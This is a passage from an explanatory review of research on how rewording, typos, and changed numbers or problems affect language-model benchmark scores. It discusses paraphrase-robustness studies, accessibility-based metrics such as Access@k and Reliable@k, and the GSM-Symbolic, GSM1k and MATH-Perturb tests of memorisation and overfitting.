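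The judge in July was GPT-4.1-mini, the same model that had written the rewordings. In a second study in October, *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 and GPT-5.4-mini instead. Five people also read a sample of the pairs, about 1,250 in July and 1,072 in October, and decided whether the two questions in each pair meant exactly the same thing. They agreed with the July procedure on 92% to 98% of pairs, depending on the benchmark. Agreement was lowest on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, at 92.4%, and rose to 97.7% with the stricter October judges. These percentages don't show how often two people would agree with each other.

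### Steady averages and changing answers

In July, Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on four benchmarks with open-ended answers, and turned off random sampling. Averaging over all wordings usually changed a model's accuracy by 0 to 5 percentage points, and never by more than 7.3. On up to 23% of questions, the label for the answer to the original wording (such as correct or incorrect) differed from the most common label across all wordings.

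| Model and benchmark | Accuracy, original wording | Accuracy, average over wordings | Questions with a different label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K | 94.0% | 89.7% | 3.1% |
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 73.7% | 9.1% |
| Qwen-3 1.7B, TruthfulQA | 16.9% | 18.3% | 23.1% |
| Qwen-3 1.7B, SimpleQA | 1.1% | 0.9% | 21.8% |
| Qwen-3 0.6B, MATH-500 | 58.9% | 55.4% | 23.3% |

Some of these changes are between a wrong answer and no attempt, because the two factual benchmarks, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, have a third label for questions the model did not attempt. On SimpleQA, Qwen-3 1.7B was right on 1.1% of the original questions and had a correct majority on 0.6%, so at most 1.7% of questions can have moved into or out of the correct group. The other 20% moved between a wrong answer and no attempt. Those changes matter to someone who wants a model to admit ignorance consistently, but they aren't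 evidence that the model knows an answer under one wording and not another.

Faulty rewordings could also cause such changes. When Faghih and colleagues required GPT-5 to approve the GSM8K rewordings as well, the share of changed labels hardly moved for weaker models, going from 12.7% to 12.8% for GPT-3.5. It fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and halved to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. The stricter sets also contained fewer rewordings per question, which may explain part of the drop, and a percentage point is only about ten questions. Even so, faulty rewordings may have caused a third to a half of the strongest models' apparent inconsistency on this benchmark.

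The drop in average accuracy on GSM8K also shrank. In the July study, all 13 models did worse on average across the wordings than on the original questions, and the six Qwen-3 models lost 5.4 points. In the October study, the same six models lost 2.1 points. The two studies kept different subsets of the questions, so the stricter judges may not explain the whole difference, but faulty paraphrases can clearly cause a drop of a few points.

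### Accessibility

In their October study, Faghih and colleagues treat a model's result on one wording of a question as a single observation of a more useful quantity, the question's accessibility. The accessibility of a question q, written A_q, is the chance that the model succeeds on a randomly chosen valid wording of q, with the instructions, tools and scoring held fixed. An evaluator estimates A_q as the share of tested wordings on which the model succeeds. If the model answers six of eight wordings correctly, the estimate is 0.75.

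Averaging A_q over the benchmark gives the mean accessibility, which is the chance of success on a random question in a random wording. Two further measures describe what happens over k independently chosen wordings of the same question, where E_q means the average over questions:

Access@k = E_q[1 − (1 − A_q)^k]

Reliable@k = E_q[A_q^k]

Access@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which is 1 − (1 − A_q)^k. It suits a programmer who can run each answer against a set of tests and try again. Reliable@k is the chance that all k attempts succeed, which matters more when a model's output goes straight into another program and nobody would notice a failure.

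Suppose a narrow model always succeeds on 70 of 100 questions, succeeds on half of the wordings of 10 more, and always fails on the other 20. A broad model always succeeds on 50 questions and succeeds on half of the wordings of the other 50. Both have a mean accessibility of 75%. On a question with A_q = 0.5, the chance that five attempts all fail is 1/32, and so is the chance that they all succeed. The broad model's Access@5 is 0.5 + 0.5 × 31/32, or 98.4%, and its Reliable@5 is 0.5 + 0.5 × 1/32, or 51.6%.

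| | Narrow model | Broad model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accessibility | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Access@2 | 77.5% | 87.5% |
| Reliable@2 | 72.5% | 62.5% |
| Access@5 | 79.7% | 98.4% |
| Reliable@5 | 70.3% | 51.6% |

Faghih and colleagues prove a general condition for such reversals. The condition uses a curve for each model that shows, at each threshold between 0 and 1, the share of questions whose accessibility is at least that high. The area under the curve equals the mean accessibility. If two models have equal means and their curves cross exactly once, the model whose curve is higher at high thresholds does at least as well on Reliable@k for every k, and no better on Access@k. In the example, the broad model's curve starts at 100% and drops to 50% above a threshold of 0.5, while the narrow model's starts at 80% and drops to 70%. The proof uses the fact that Reliable@k raises A_q to a power, which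 favors a model whose successes concentrate on certain questions, while Access@k has diminishing returns, which favors a model that spreads them out.

Putting the estimated accessibility directly into these formulas gives biased results, because an evaluator has only a few wordings of each question. For the question with six successes in eight, 0.75^5 would give a Reliable@5 of 24%. The unbiased method calculates the share of all possible groups of five wordings that contain only successes. Six of the 56 groups do, so the estimate is 11%.

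### Models with nearly equal averages

The October study covers six benchmarks and 18 to 21 models on each, with a median of seven to ten wordings per question. Faghih and colleagues call a question brittle for a model if the model gets some tested wordings right and others wrong. For the median model, 55% of questions were brittle on TruthfulQA, 37% on MMLU, and between 20% and 24% on GSM8K, MATH-500 and BFCL, a test of whether models call software functions correctly. Only 6% were brittle on SimpleQA, because most models got nearly every question wrong.

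The remaining faulty rewordings could affect these figures. People rejected 2.3% of the GSM8K pairs in the sample. If faulty rewordings are spread at random, a question with six rewordings has a 13% chance of having at least one, which isn't far below the 20% of questions that were brittle. A faulty rewording doesn't always lead to a wrong answer, but an evaluator should read the failed wordings before calling a strong model unreliable.

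Of 118 pairs of models whose mean accessibility differed by at most 2 points, 62 (53%) ranked in opposite orders on Access@5 and Reliable@5. Such reversals are likely when means are similar. For any model, Access@2 and Reliable@2 add up to exactly twice the mean accessibility, so if two models have equal means, a lead on one measure means an equal deficit on the other. Similar reasoning applies at k = 5. The size of the reversals is more informative than their number. In 11 of the 118 pairs, the models differed by more than 2 points on both Access@5 and Reliable@5, and in eight of those pairs, both differences were statistically significant.

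The largest reversal was on MMLU, between LLaMA-3 8B and LLaMA-3.1 8B. Their mean accessibilities were within 0.1 points of each other, but LLaMA-3 8B led by 10.0 points on Reliable@5 and trailed by 9.3 points on Access@5. On BFCL, GPT-5.4-Mini led the small Qwen-3 1.7B by 9.6 points on Reliable@5 and trailed it by 6.8 points on Access@5. On the questions each could solve at all, the Qwen model needed 1.92 attempts on average and GPT-5.4-Mini needed 1.50, a difference that matters to a buyer who pays for each attempt.

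Access@k is hard to interpret on multiple-choice tests because a model can guess the right answer. On MMLU, where each question has four options, a model that guessed at random on each wording would have an Access@5 of 76% and a Reliable@5 of 0.1%. Some of the apparent breadth of models on MMLU may therefore be luck. In July, Faghih and colleagues argued that one correct answer among several wordings is strong evidence of knowledge, but their argument depends on the model writing a free answer, which it is very unlikely to get right by chance.

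An evaluator can measure accessibility with no more queries than an ordinary run by testing two wordings of half the questions. On the four benchmarks with at least 600 questions, Faghih and colleagues found that this method estimated the mean accessibility, Access@2 and Reliable@2 of every model to within 5 points at least 95% of the time. However, the average becomes less precise. With the variances from the earlier example of 200 items, its standard error would rise from 3.2 points for 200 items in one wording to 4.2 points for 100 items in two.

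### Separating wording from random variation

To separate the effect of wording from random variation, Faghih and colleagues gave four models questions from three benchmarks, with seven wordings of each question, and randomly sampled five answers to each wording. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, two answers to different wordings of a question differed in correctness more often than two answers to the same wording. The exception was LLaMA-3.1 8B on SimpleQA. The model answered only about 1% of those questions correctly, so its answers could rarely differ in correctness.

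Two answers by Qwen-3 8B to the same TruthfulQA question disagreed 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when it differed. Sampling therefore accounts for 38% (6.6/17.2) of the variation within questions.

Giving a model five different wordings of a question, instead of the same wording five times, raised the chance that it succeeded at least once by 1.1 to 9.7 percentage points and lowered the chance that it succeeded all five times by 0.5 to 11.3 points. Evaluators often measure a model's reliability by repeating a single prompt. Judging by these results, they overestimate how reliable it will be for users who phrase the request differently.

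A model can give different answers to the same question even with random sampling turned off, because the software that runs it can introduce small differences. When four models answered the GSM8K set a second time under identical settings, between 1.2% and 2.3% of their outcomes changed. These changes altered the measured accessibility of 5.5% to 11.6% of questions, so a difference of that size between two versions of a model could be noise. Moving to a larger model in the same family altered the measured accessibility of 29% of questions on the same benchmark, well above that noise level.

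A change that raises a model's accuracy on the original questions can also make it less reliable when those questions are reworded. When Faghih and colleagues switched on the reasoning mode of Qwen3-8B, which makes the model work through a problem at length before answering, its accuracy on the original MMLU wordings rose by 6.2 points, but the share of questions it answered correctly under every wording fell by 4.4 points.

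### Typos, padding and paraphrases

Brittlebench covers a wider range of changes than paraphrasing. Romanou and colleagues sort them into four groups:

- Changes to words, such as typos, missing function words, extra spaces, and words split in two or run together.
- Padding, which puts a row of spaces, quotation marks or line breaks before and after the prompt.
- Additions, such as a persona for the model, an emotional appeal, or a paraphrase placed alongside the original question.
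- Paraphrases by GPT-4o, which change the vocabulary, the syntax or both.

They applied these changes to six multiple-choice benchmarks. The table gives the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, from the most harmful change in each group.

| Group | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to words | 6.5 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Padding | 1.9 | 0.8 | 6.7 | 5.4 |
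| Additions | 1.6 | 4.8 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Paraphrases | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Seven of the eight models lost at most 1.2 points on paraphrased questions, and two of these, both Llama 3.1 models, scored slightly higher. Typos alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 4.3 points and GPT-5's by 9.3. But the default setting gives each word a 50% chance of containing a typo, far more than most users produce, so the typo results are better evidence about badly garbled text than about ordinary typos.

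GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning, was the exception on paraphrases, losing 4.6 to 5.7 points. The loss varied so much between benchmarks that the 95% interval for the 5.7-point loss runs from 0.7 to 12.4. GPT-5 also lost 3.7 points when extra spaces were added around punctuation, so much of its loss on paraphrases may come from any change to the original text and not from the new wording in particular. When Romanou and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step, its accuracy rose, but its average loss under three of the most damaging changes to words shrank only from 2.8 to 2.4 points. Both commercial models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, date from 2025, and their makers have since released several stronger ones.

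Llama 3.1 8B had the largest loss in the main results, falling from 43% to 22% with quotation marks around the prompt. When the prompt also included solved examples, its score with quotation marks was 11%, well below chance. Brittlebench counts only answers inside a particular tag, so many of the model's answers were probably marked wrong for their format, a problem similar to the scoring artefacts behind the early findings on templates. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, changes to words reduced the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 37% to 1%. Models copied broken words from the prompt into their code, which then didn't run.

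Romanou and colleagues split the variance of scores into an item part and a prompt part, both of which can be calculated from accessibility. For a question with accessibility A_q, the variance of scores between wordings is A_q(1 − A_q), which is zero if all wordings give the same result and largest if half succeed. The prompt part is the average of this variance over all questions, and the item part is the variance of A_q across questions. In the earlier example, wording would account for 13% of the variance in the narrow model's scores and 67% in the broad model's, although their average scores are the same.

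In Brittlebench, changes to the prompt accounted for roughly half of the total variance for most open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. These shares depend on which changes the evaluator includes, and a harsher set would raise them. They also combine all four groups of changes, so they don't measure how much variance ordinary paraphrasing causes by itself. Because each prompt was run only once, the shares include some random variation in the output.

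### Rankings under rewording

In Brittlebench, a single change to the prompts altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. These include cases where only two neighbouring models swapped places, which lowers the rank correlation with the original order from 1 to 0.94. Two separate swaps lower it to 0.89. Paraphrasing disturbed the ranking slightly, with an average correlation between 0.84 and 0.89 for the three kinds of paraphrase. Adding line breaks around the prompt disturbed it much more, with an average of 0.63.

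*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) found that paraphrasing questions lowered most models' scores but largely preserved the models' ranking. The researchers had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of nearly 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, and tested 34 models. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 scored lower on the paraphrases. Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that keep their order under paraphrasing minus the share that reverse, was above 0.9 on every benchmark.

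These findings are compatible because the models that Lunardi and colleagues tested ranged from 24% to 87% in average accuracy, and a change of a few points cannot reorder models that are 20 points apart. Thirty-four models form 561 pairs, and a tau of 0.9 still allows about 28 of them to reverse. Buyers usually choose between models with similar scores, where reversals are most likely. Faghih and colleagues found the same contrast in their October study. Rankings by accuracy and by mean accessibility had correlations of 0.90 to 0.99, but many nearly tied models switched places once the researchers measured dependability.

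Individual answers in Lunardi and colleagues' data were also less stable than the rankings. The same model gave more than one answer across the six wordings for between 15% and 30% of questions, depending on the benchmark. Some of the weakest models were consistent because they chose the same option almost regardless of the question. Among models with more than 15 billion parameters, however, the more accurate ones were also more consistent.

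Lower scores on paraphrases could mean that models had memorised the original questions from their training data. Lunardi and colleagues suggest this because scores tended to fall for more models on older benchmarks, but with only six benchmarks the trend was not statistically significant. Faghih and colleagues found many questions that a model answered wrongly in the original wording but correctly when reworded, which memorisation alone cannot explain. Faulty paraphrases could also lower scores, and Lunardi and colleagues offer only indirect evidence that theirs were good. Models gave more distinct answers as the number of paraphrases grew, and average accuracy was the same on the first and fifth paraphrases, but faulty paraphrases could produce both patterns. Lunardi and colleagues also told GPT-4o mini to complete any sentence fragment, which could spoil questions from HellaSwag, where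 the task is to choose how an unfinished passage continues.

### How machine-written rewordings differ from what people write

Romanou and colleagues offer two explanations for why paraphrasing lowered scores so little. Models may cope well with paraphrasing, or GPT-4o's paraphrases may be easier to answer than the originals, because GPT-4o standardises the language or because models do better on model-written text. The Llama 3.1 models' gains fit the second explanation. GPT-5's losses count against it, since GPT-5 might be expected to do well on GPT-4o's style, as both come from the same company. To decide between the explanations, an evaluator would have to test the same models on human and machine paraphrases of the same questions.

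There is stronger evidence that machine-written rewordings are narrow. The checks for meaning favour tidy sentences that state every condition. Lunardi and colleagues also told their paraphraser to avoid negations, which rules out some natural ways of asking. *Say It Another Way* (Chataigner, Ma and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model left to paraphrase freely misses some kinds of variation altogether, leaving certain users unrepresented. Its method, AUGMENT, asks for five kinds of change: different prepositions, synonyms, a switch between active and passive, a formal style, and features of African American English.

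Requesting a specific kind of rewording can reveal effects that an average hides. On BBQ, a benchmark of social stereotypes, AUGMENT's paraphrases lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy by only 0.1% relative to the original, but formal style raised it by 1.9% and synonyms lowered it by 1.6%. On MMLU's global facts questions, free paraphrasing raised Gemma3-12B's accuracy by 2.4%, while formal style lowered it by 4.4%. An evaluator with only the free paraphrases would have expected the model to do slightly better than average for people who write formally, when it might do worse.

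More varied rewordings are also harder to check. Chataigner and colleagues had people annotate 4,452 paraphrases for whether they followed the instruction, kept the meaning and sounded natural. Agreement between two annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is the agreement expected by chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.76 or higher for prepositions but only 0.16 to 0.23 for synonyms, mostly because the annotators disagreed about what sounds natural. People approved only 43% of the switches between active and passive that the automatic filter accepted. This weakens one of the study's most striking results, a drop of nearly 12% in Gemma3-12B's accuracy on abstract algebra after such switches. None of the annotators had formal expertise in African American English, so their judgements of paraphrases in that dialect are also uncertain.

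AUGMENT aims to reflect how users write, but its rules come from linguistic research rather than from records of users' requests, which are hard to obtain for privacy reasons. In their July study, Faghih and colleagues describe their measurements as conservative lower bounds on the instability users would encounter. If all the wordings are valid, this is true of the number of brittle questions, which a model answers correctly in some wordings and incorrectly in others, because testing more wordings can't reduce that number. But faulty rewordings inflate it, and the bound doesn't apply to average accuracy, which could be higher or lower with the wordings people use.

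Accessibility also weights every tested wording equally. If a model succeeds on six of eight wordings, its estimated accessibility is 75%. But if 60% of the people who ask that question use one of the two failing wordings, at most 40% of them get a correct answer. Faghih and colleagues suggest weighting the wordings by how often people use them, which would require a sample of real requests. That sample would also include requests that leave out a price or a quantity, and the best response to these may be to ask for the missing information. The equivalence checks are designed to reject such requests because their meaning differs from that of the original question.

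## New numbers and new problems in tests of mathematics

Rewording a question leaves its answer unchanged, so a model that memorised the answer during training may get every version right. An evaluator has to change the problem itself to rule this out. School mathematics suits such tests because each new problem still has one correct answer.

In this section, coverage means how broadly a test samples the possible problems of a given kind. Three benchmarks from 2024 and 2025 make increasingly large changes to existing math tests. GSM-Symbolic puts new names and numbers into existing problems, GSM1k consists of newly written problems of the same kind, and MATH-Perturb includes problems with small edits that make the original solution method fail.

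### New names and numbers

GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems also used in the paraphrasing studies, dates from 2021. Its 1,319 test questions are public, so later models may have trained on them. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of these questions into templates. Each template contains a problem's text with gaps for the names and numbers, a permitted range for each number, and conditions, such as requiring a division to give a whole number. A program fills the gaps and computes the answer.

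One of the problems, about a child's toys, has this template in shortened form: "[Name] has x building blocks, y stuffed animals and z stacking rings. A tube of bouncy balls brings the total to t toys. How many balls were in the tube?" The answer is t − x − y − z. The table shows the original values, the template's ranges and two possible instances.

| | Blocks (x) | Animals (y) | Rings (z) | Total (t) | Answer |
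|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | 31 | 8 | 9 | 62 | 14 |
| Range in the template | 5–100 | 5–100 | 5–100 | 100–500 | 85–200 |
| Instance 1 | 60 | 45 | 30 | 250 | 115 |
| Instance 2 | 22 | 71 | 14 | 203 | 96 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues generated 50 instances of each template to make 50 versions of a 100-question test. They checked ten instances per template by hand and reviewed any question that fewer than two models answered correctly. They tested 25 models, most of them small open ones, with eight solved examples in each prompt. The table gives the results for six models, in percent. The figure after ± is the standard deviation across the 50 versions, and the last two columns show results for harder variants of the test.

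| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two added conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96 | 92.7 ± 1.8 | 94.0 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.9 ± 1.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88 | 82.1 ± 3.4 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Gemma2-9B, instruction-tuned | 87 | 79.1 ± 3.0 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74 | 74.6 ± 2.9 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| Phi-2 | 53 | 41.4 ± 3.6 | 8.9 | 11.2 |

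Of the 25 models, 22 had a lower average score on the new versions than on the original questions. Gemma2-9B's score differed by more than 12 points between the versions where it did best and worst, and Phi-3.5-mini's by about 15. Scores stayed close to the original ones when only the names were changed, and most of the drop came from changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected that some test questions had leaked into the models' training data. They also hypothesised that language models imitate solution steps from their training data rather than reason logically.

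### Added conditions and irrelevant clauses

Mirzadeh and colleagues made problems harder by adding conditions. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour-long call costs $31. If the price drops again to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, the call costs $24, and a 25% discount on bills above $10 reduces that to $18. Adding two conditions cut Gemma2-9B's score almost in half but hardly changed o1-preview's. These variants require more steps, so a lower score on them shows how quickly performance falls as problems get longer, not that the model is inconsistent.

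In another variant, Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause that sounds relevant but should not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama-3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Every model's score fell sharply on this variant, and commentators often cited the result as evidence that language models cannot reason.

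*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a replication from March 2026, suggests that many such clauses are ambiguous. It used Claude Opus 4.6 to write new irrelevant clauses for 945 questions because Apple, where most of the GSM-Symbolic researchers worked, had not released the originals. With the new clauses added, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost about as much accuracy as models had in 2024. But when GPT-5.5 checked the clauses, it classified only 117 as truly irrelevant. It rejected one about the same bags holding 8 kg last season, which a reader might take as the weight to use. It kept one about a discount on orders larger than the one in the question. On the 117 remaining questions, the models lost between 0 and 2 points, and none of the losses was statistically distinguishable from zero.

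The version of GPT-4o tested was the one current in 2024, so progress in the models can't explain why its losses disappeared. However, a model did the filtering, and it may have kept the clauses that are easiest for models to ignore. When a second model did the filtering, it kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, and accuracy again didn't drop significantly. The sample is also small. With 117 questions, an accuracy of 95% has a standard error of 2 points, so a real loss of a few points could have gone unnoticed.

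### How much chance and larger numbers explain

Shortly after GSM-Symbolic appeared, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, argued that chance could account for most of the individual drops. Phi-3.5-mini, for example, answered 88 of the 100 original questions correctly and averaged 82.1% on the new versions. To see how uncertain the 88% is, they used a Wilson interval, which contains every true accuracy p for which the observed score is within 1.96 standard errors:

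|0.88 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/100)

Solving for p gives an interval from 80.2% to 93.0%. The average on the new versions lies inside it, so the model may be equally good at both kinds of question and have scored higher on the originals by chance.

Mirzadeh and colleagues had used a different test, in which they treated the 88% as exact. But that score comes from a single set of 100 questions, so it is about as uncertain as the score on any one of the new sets. The 50 new scores have a standard deviation of 3.4 points, so their mean has a standard error of only 0.5 points, and the 5.9-point drop looks like 12 standard errors. Compared with the spread of the individual scores, 88% is 1.7 standard deviations above the mean. A normal distribution produces a value at least that far from its mean about 8% of the time.

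When Ivanova and colleagues tested the models separately, only four of the 25 showed a significant difference between the original questions and the new versions, with three doing worse on the new versions and one doing better. Two of these four results are doubtful because the published table seems to contain a copying error. It gives identical GSM-Symbolic scores for Gemma-7B and its instruction-tuned version, although their scores on the original questions are 17 points apart. It does the same for Llama-3-8B and its instruction-tuned version, whose original scores are 13 points apart. The evidence for a general decline is somewhat better. Across seven models that Ivanova and colleagues chose to be largely independent of one another, the decline was just significant (p = 0.047), but in a second set of seven smaller models it was not (p = 0.078).

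These tests for single models treat the original and new questions as unrelated samples, although both come from the same 100 problems. Pairing them gives a more sensitive test because the difficulty of each problem partly cancels out. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models and analysed the results with a statistical model that estimates each problem's difficulty. Performance changed significantly for eight of the models, including Phi-3.5-mini but not the untuned Gemma-7B. With 20 tests at the 5% level, chance alone would produce about one such result.

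The new numbers are also larger than the old ones. In the toy problem, the total was originally 62 but is at least 100 in the template, so the template cannot reproduce the original question. Ivanova and colleagues measured how reliably two models add numbers of different lengths, then estimated how often each would get all three calculations in the toy problem right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimate was 82.1% with the template's ranges and 86.6% with smaller ranges that include the original values. The 4.5-point gap is close to the 5.9 points the model lost, but it comes from a single template. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the gap was only 0.8 points.

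Długosz and colleagues confirmed that the whole dataset has larger numbers than the original questions. When they controlled for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight models. Larger numbers explain less of the drop in Gemma2-9B. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the calculations that its instruction-tuned version wrote out, and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic. On a problem with four calculations, that difference would lower accuracy by about 2 points, but the model's accuracy fell by 7.9.

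Ivanova and colleagues also considered the spread across the 50 versions unremarkable. If Phi-3.5-mini had an independent 82.1% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, its scores would have a standard deviation of 3.8 points, slightly more than the 3.4 observed. In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that a model that truly understood a problem would solve every version of it, so its score should hardly vary.

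All 50 versions use the same 100 problems, so a model's scores can differ between versions only if it solves some instances of a problem and fails others. Phi-3.5-mini's scores have a standard deviation of 0.034 over 100 questions, which corresponds to a variance within problems of 0.034² × 100, or about 0.11 per question. The total variance of right-or-wrong scores at its accuracy of 82.1% is 0.15, so about three-quarters of the variance is within problems. The same calculation gives about half for Gemma2-9B. Whether these models got a problem right therefore often depended on the particular names and numbers, though the calculation can't separate faulty reasoning from slips in arithmetic.

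In some later work, small open models still score lower on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2026) reports this for Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen models. Letting a model run code should prevent arithmetic slips, but *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) found on 1,000 problems that it did not reduce the drop, although the differences between the methods were not significant. In November 2026, *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) repeated the explanation that the drop reflects memorisation. That may be true of some models. Długosz and colleagues found no other explanation for the drop in Gemma2-9B and Mathstral-7B. But in five of their eight affected models, including these two, the drop was no longer significant under any of four other prompt formats, so it also depends on the instruction template.

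### Newly written problems

The 5,000 questions in GSM-Symbolic are versions of only 100 problems, which limits how well they represent school mathematics in general. For Gemma2-9B, the variance formula gives a standard error of 2.8 points if the 100 problems are a random sample of a larger population. About 1,200 separate problems would reduce the standard error to 1.2 points.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, commissioned GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems written by people for the data company Scale AI without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and had to invent a new one that took a given number of steps to solve. The requested step counts followed the distribution in GSM8K.

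The writers produced 2,108 problems. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded the problems where the two answers differed, which left 1,419. A further quality check left 1,375. Their answers were slightly larger numbers than those in GSM8K, so Zhang and colleagues removed another 170 problems to make the sizes match. This avoids the problem with larger numbers in GSM-Symbolic. The project cost about $180,000, or $150 per problem in the final set.

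Zhang and colleagues checked the match in three ways:

- People who saw four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.
- In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems and 4.4 GSM1k problems, so the new set may be slightly easier.
- GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which could not have trained on GSM8K because they were built without data from after its release, did about equally well on both sets.

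These checks make it unlikely that harder problems explain a large drop on GSM1k. But the difficulty match is approximate, because only 14 people took the timed test and the two early models could solve few problems of either kind.

Yi-6B-Chat had the largest drop, 8 percentage points, from 43.7% to 35.7%. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL, a model trained specifically for mathematics, fell from 82.6% to 75.4%, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 75.2% to 69.0%. At least 17 models dropped by more than 1.96 standard errors. Nearly all Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new problems, whatever their size. The leading models of 2024, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop, and some Claude models did slightly better on GSM1k.

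To find out whether memorisation caused the drops, Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test questions, which is usually higher if the model has trained on that text. Models that assigned the questions a higher probability tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of 0.36, where 1 would mean that the two orders were identical. The correlation is weak, and several models do not fit it. Llemma, a family of mathematical models with public training data, assigned the questions a high probability and had trained on a few of them, but showed hardly any drop. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops despite assigning the questions a relatively low probability.

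A developer can overfit a model to a benchmark without the model seeing the test questions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers collected training data that resembled GSM8K, or chose between versions of a model by their GSM8K scores. Either practice would raise the public test score more than the ability the test is supposed to measure. Searching the training data for copied questions would not reveal either one, so there is a reason to write new questions even when a developer has removed the test set from the training data.

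An overfitted model could still solve problems whose answers it could not have memorised. Phi-2 solved half of the new problems, although it scored 6 points lower on them than on the original test. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of overfitting. Zhang and colleagues thought it unlikely that the company had protected only its largest model from leaked test data. They thought it more likely that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems in general, even if it has seen the test.

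Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private at first but committed to publishing it by June 2025. Once a problem set is public, later models may have been trained on its problems, so their scores on it have the same weakness as scores on GSM8K.

### Small edits that change the method

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested in *MATH-Perturb* whether models still use a familiar method when it no longer applies. They started from 279 problems at the highest difficulty level of MATH, the set of competition problems. Twelve doctoral students wrote two edited versions of each problem. The simple edit, usually a change of numbers, keeps the original method valid, while the hard edit makes it fail. Both edits change the answer while altering as little text as possible, and a second person checked each one.

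In one of the original problems, three of ten people sitting around a table are chosen at random to give a presentation, and the task is to find the probability that they sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people and ten groups of three neighbours, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard edit, the three present in a set order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. The three must still be neighbours, but the person in the middle must also present second, which happens a third of the time, so the answer is 1/36. In the example that Huang and colleagues printed, Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlooked the new condition and answered 1/12. It solved the problem in half of 20 attempts, and about 30% of its mistakes were of this kind.

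The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of five of the 18 models. They had to work without tools, because a short program could solve many of the problems by trying every possibility.

| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
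| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |

All 18 models did much worse on the hard edits, but these problems are also harder in themselves. Raising the degree of a polynomial, for example, can require a more advanced theorem. To estimate how much memorisation contributed to the errors, Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong answers from each of two models, o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on problems where the model had solved an easier version. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude's to memorised methods or assumptions. With only 20 answers, the 95% interval for o1-mini's share runs from about 22% to 61%. If the 40% applied to the whole drop, memorisation would account for about 6 of the 16 points that o1-mini lost.

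Huang and colleagues also placed the original problem and its solution in the prompt. This helped nearly every model on the simple edits. On the hard edits, most models gained less than 5 points overall, because the example helped them solve some problems they had failed but misled them on others they had solved. It misled the stronger models more, since they are better at learning from an example in the prompt. None of these models is current, but evaluators could test newer ones by editing harder problems in the same way.

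### What each change can detect

Changing the numbers can reveal memorised answers, which rewording cannot. The clearest case in the MATH-Perturb results is MetaMath-13B, a model trained for mathematics. It solved 32% of the original problems from MATH's public training set but only 5% of those from the test set. After simple edits that changed the answers, it solved 7% of the first group and 8% of the second, so its advantage on the training problems disappeared. Paraphrasing the problems would have kept the old answers correct, so it could have left much of that advantage in place.

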